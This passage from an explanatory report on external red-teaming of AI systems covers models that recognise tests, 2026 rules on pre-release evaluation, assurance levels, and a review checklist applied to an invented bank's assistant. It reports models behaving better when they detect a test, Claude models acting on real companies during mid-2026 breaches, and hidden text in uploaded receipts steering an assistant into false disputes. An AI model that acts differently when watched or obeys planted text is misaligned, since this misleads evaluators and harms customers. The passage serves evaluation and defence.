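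The breaches of mid-2026 also support the argument. Claude models reached real companies partly because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about an internet connection. Asking each company to describe the test environment and comparing the answers might have revealed the misunderstanding, which cleverer prompts could not have done.

However, many teams already test complete products, including Microsoft's AI Red Team and the testing firms in Singapore's pilot. This addresses the complaint about bare models fairly well, but not the one about timing, since nearly all of these products were finished or close to it.

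The proposal also gives the red team most of a risk department's work, since the team must examine staff incentives, company structure and the business case as well as the software. A team with four weeks will do this badly. A reasonable compromise is to have two or three members of the future red team question the design before anyone builds it, and bring in the attackers later. The report can then list the assumptions they challenged. A reader who finds none should assume that the team tested only what it was given.

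### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-run red-team exercise can give a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars once passed emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to detect the tests. A model may do this without being programmed to, because its training data includes a great deal about AI testing and it may detect clues such as a customer named "Test User 14" or an address like "1 Example Street".

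CAISI and the network of government institutes both reported cases of this in 2026. Models can also make the opposite mistake, as Claude did in the mid-2026 breaches when it explained away evidence that its targets were real.

The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose it always behaves well when it does, and fails at its normal rate when it doesn't:

true failure rate = measured failure rate / (1 − share of tests recognised)

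If a model never fails a test it recognises, the measured failure rate will be too low. A measured rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 4% if the model recognised half the tests, and 20% if it recognised nine in ten. The measured rate can also be too high, because a model that thinks nothing is at stake may do things in a test that it would refuse to do for a real customer.

Testers can look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised a test, as outside testers of GPT-5 did. They can then compare how often the model failed when it mentioned a test and when it didn't. This comparison is useful but not conclusive, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Testers can also make some tests much more realistic than others. If the failure rate rises with realism, the less realistic tests probably understated how often the model fails.

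Realism can conflict with safety. The invented bank's made-up shops have ".test" addresses, which keep the assistant away from real businesses, but a model can immediately recognise that ending as a sign of a test. The bank could instead register a few ordinary-looking addresses itself, which costs very little and still involves no outsiders. After the launch, it can also compare the assistant's behaviour in real conversations with its behaviour in the tests. A report that doesn't discuss whether the model could tell it was being tested is now out of date, at least for a system that can act on its own.

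### What official rules ask for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as authority for a compulsory licence.

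The White House completed its AI framework by the early August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the hacking test and the threshold, but not the framework. An official replied that this didn't mean the administration would broadcast it to everyone. According to the sources for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excludes open models and doesn't clearly define state-of-the-art capability or a national security risk. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. This is good advice for any exercise because it avoids much of the problem of testing one version and releasing another.

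The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records in August and sued over the secrecy on 1 September. The group believes the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Formally that goes too far, since developers can decline to take part, but they may not feel free to do so after seeing the government force Claude Fable 5 offline in June. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, likewise calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

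The government first released 132 pages, and Marcus (2026) stressed how partial this disclosure was in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October the government refused to release another 30 records, despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. One is the seven-page framework itself, and most of the others are messages telling AI companies which partners may have early access to a model. The government's grounds include national security, confidential business information and legal privilege, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The site had found no court ruling on those grounds by early November.

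Even with the framework, outsiders couldn't check the NSA's verdicts, because the NSA both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on developers for funding. These assessors would be independent of developers but less clearly independent of the government, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

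CAISI also has separate testing agreements with individual developers. It has renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate any model that could pose a systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception could apply often, because few qualified testers have no ties to a large developer. Although the code is voluntary, the Act is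 law and set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US bill from July 2026, would require independent audits under national rules that vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Massachusetts Senate has voted to require that independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The state House's version of the bill has no such rule, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

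A bank's board can't rely on any of these rules, because they apply to the developer's model and to dangers such as hacking. The developer's participation is a mildly good sign about the developer, but a model that passed every official test could still open false card disputes.

### How much an outside test can assure

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of certainty. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend mostly on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

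| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
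| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The best current practice reaches only the first level of the paper's scale. Today's outside tests can be thorough and honest and still miss something that a developer deliberately hides. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. But we would hardly expect such a group to rate its own current work at the bottom of the scale, which makes the rating more believable.

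The levels are for developers, but a bank can borrow the idea by marking each claim in a report with how the testers know it. In the invented case, the engineer read the lookup tool's code and attacked the tool directly, so the testers don't have to take the software firm's word that F-07 is fixed. They have only the developer's word that it will train the next version to resist hidden text.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades developers on their safety practices twice a year. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts judged nine companies. In risk assessment, the part that covers testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+ and xAI got a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI came first because of its broad set of evaluations and its varied use of outside testers.

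Only three of the six indicators behind these grades concern outsiders: independent review of the company's evaluations, outside safety tests before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. The reviewers worked from public documents and a survey that four of the companies didn't answer, so a company that tests well but says little would also score badly. Better evidence might change the order of the top three, but I expect the gap between a C+ and an F would remain.

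The Future of Life Institute's remarks on how companies make decisions are more useful than its grades. It found no procedure at xAI that connects a dangerous test result to the decision to release. At OpenAI, the leadership can override its safety advisory group, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear who could stop a release against the executives' wishes. More outside testers wouldn't solve these problems, which arise after the testers hand in their report.

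### Twelve questions for a report

Several of these questions are adapted from the list in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. The answers are for the invented bank as of the afternoon of Friday 26 February.

| Question | The invented bank's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Who set the scope, and what did they leave out? | The chief risk officer. The report lists the scenarios the team dropped and the software firm's objection to testing forged receipts. |
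| 2. Did anyone question the design before the tests? | No. The team first saw the assistant in January, when it was nearly finished. |
| 3. Who did the testing, and what do they gain from a good result? | People from all four organisations. The testing firm has a fixed fee, but nobody asked how much of its income comes from the bank. |
| 4. How much time did each risk get? | Uploaded documents got about half the hours. Long conversations got one afternoon. |
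| 5. What could the testers see and use? | The complete assistant, the model without the software firm's filters, diagrams and logs. |
| 6. Is the released version the one they tested? | No. The bank changed how disputes work on the last day. |
| 7. Could the system tell that it was in a test? | Possibly. The shops' addresses ended in ".test", and nobody looked for signs of recognition. |
| 8. Who decided what counted as a failure, and when? | The team wrote yes/no definitions before the tests, and people checked the automatic grader. |
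| 9. Does every finding have an owner, a date and a retest? | Nearly. The developer has given no date for the weakness inside the model. |
| 10. What did the repairs make worse? | The filter raised refusals of honest requests from 3% to 7%. Rejected receipts now go to an employee. |
| 11. Who has read the full report, and what can't others see? | The chief risk officer has read it. The working attacks stay with the people making repairs, and the testing firm may publish after 90 days. |
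| 12. Who accepted the remaining risk, and when does the result expire? | The chief risk officer, until 1 June or the next version of the model. |

One bad answer can matter more than the other eleven, so a reader shouldn't add up the good ones. The bank did well on the questions its agreement covered from the start, such as access and definitions. One email would get the missing answer about the testing firm's income. Spending only an afternoon on long conversations left a real gap, but the bank can fill it in March, since an assistant that can't open disputes does less damage if a persistent user gets past its safeguards.

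The sixth answer is the worrying one. The team tested an assistant that opened disputes, but on Monday customers will get one that fills in a form for an employee to check. The new version is almost certainly safer, but nobody has attacked it. Hidden text in a receipt could still make the assistant enter the wrong shop or amount, and the bank is relying on the employee to notice. The residual-risk statement includes the risk that a tired employee may approve a false dispute, but no estimate of how often this would happen.

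A board member could ask for that estimate before the launch. The testers' permission runs out on Friday, so the four organisations would have to bring forward the extension they planned for March. The testers would then mix ten false forms with 90 correct ones and give them to the employee late in a normal shift. If the employee approves three of the false forms, the employee's check is too weak to be the main protection, and the bank can launch on Monday with document uploads switched off.
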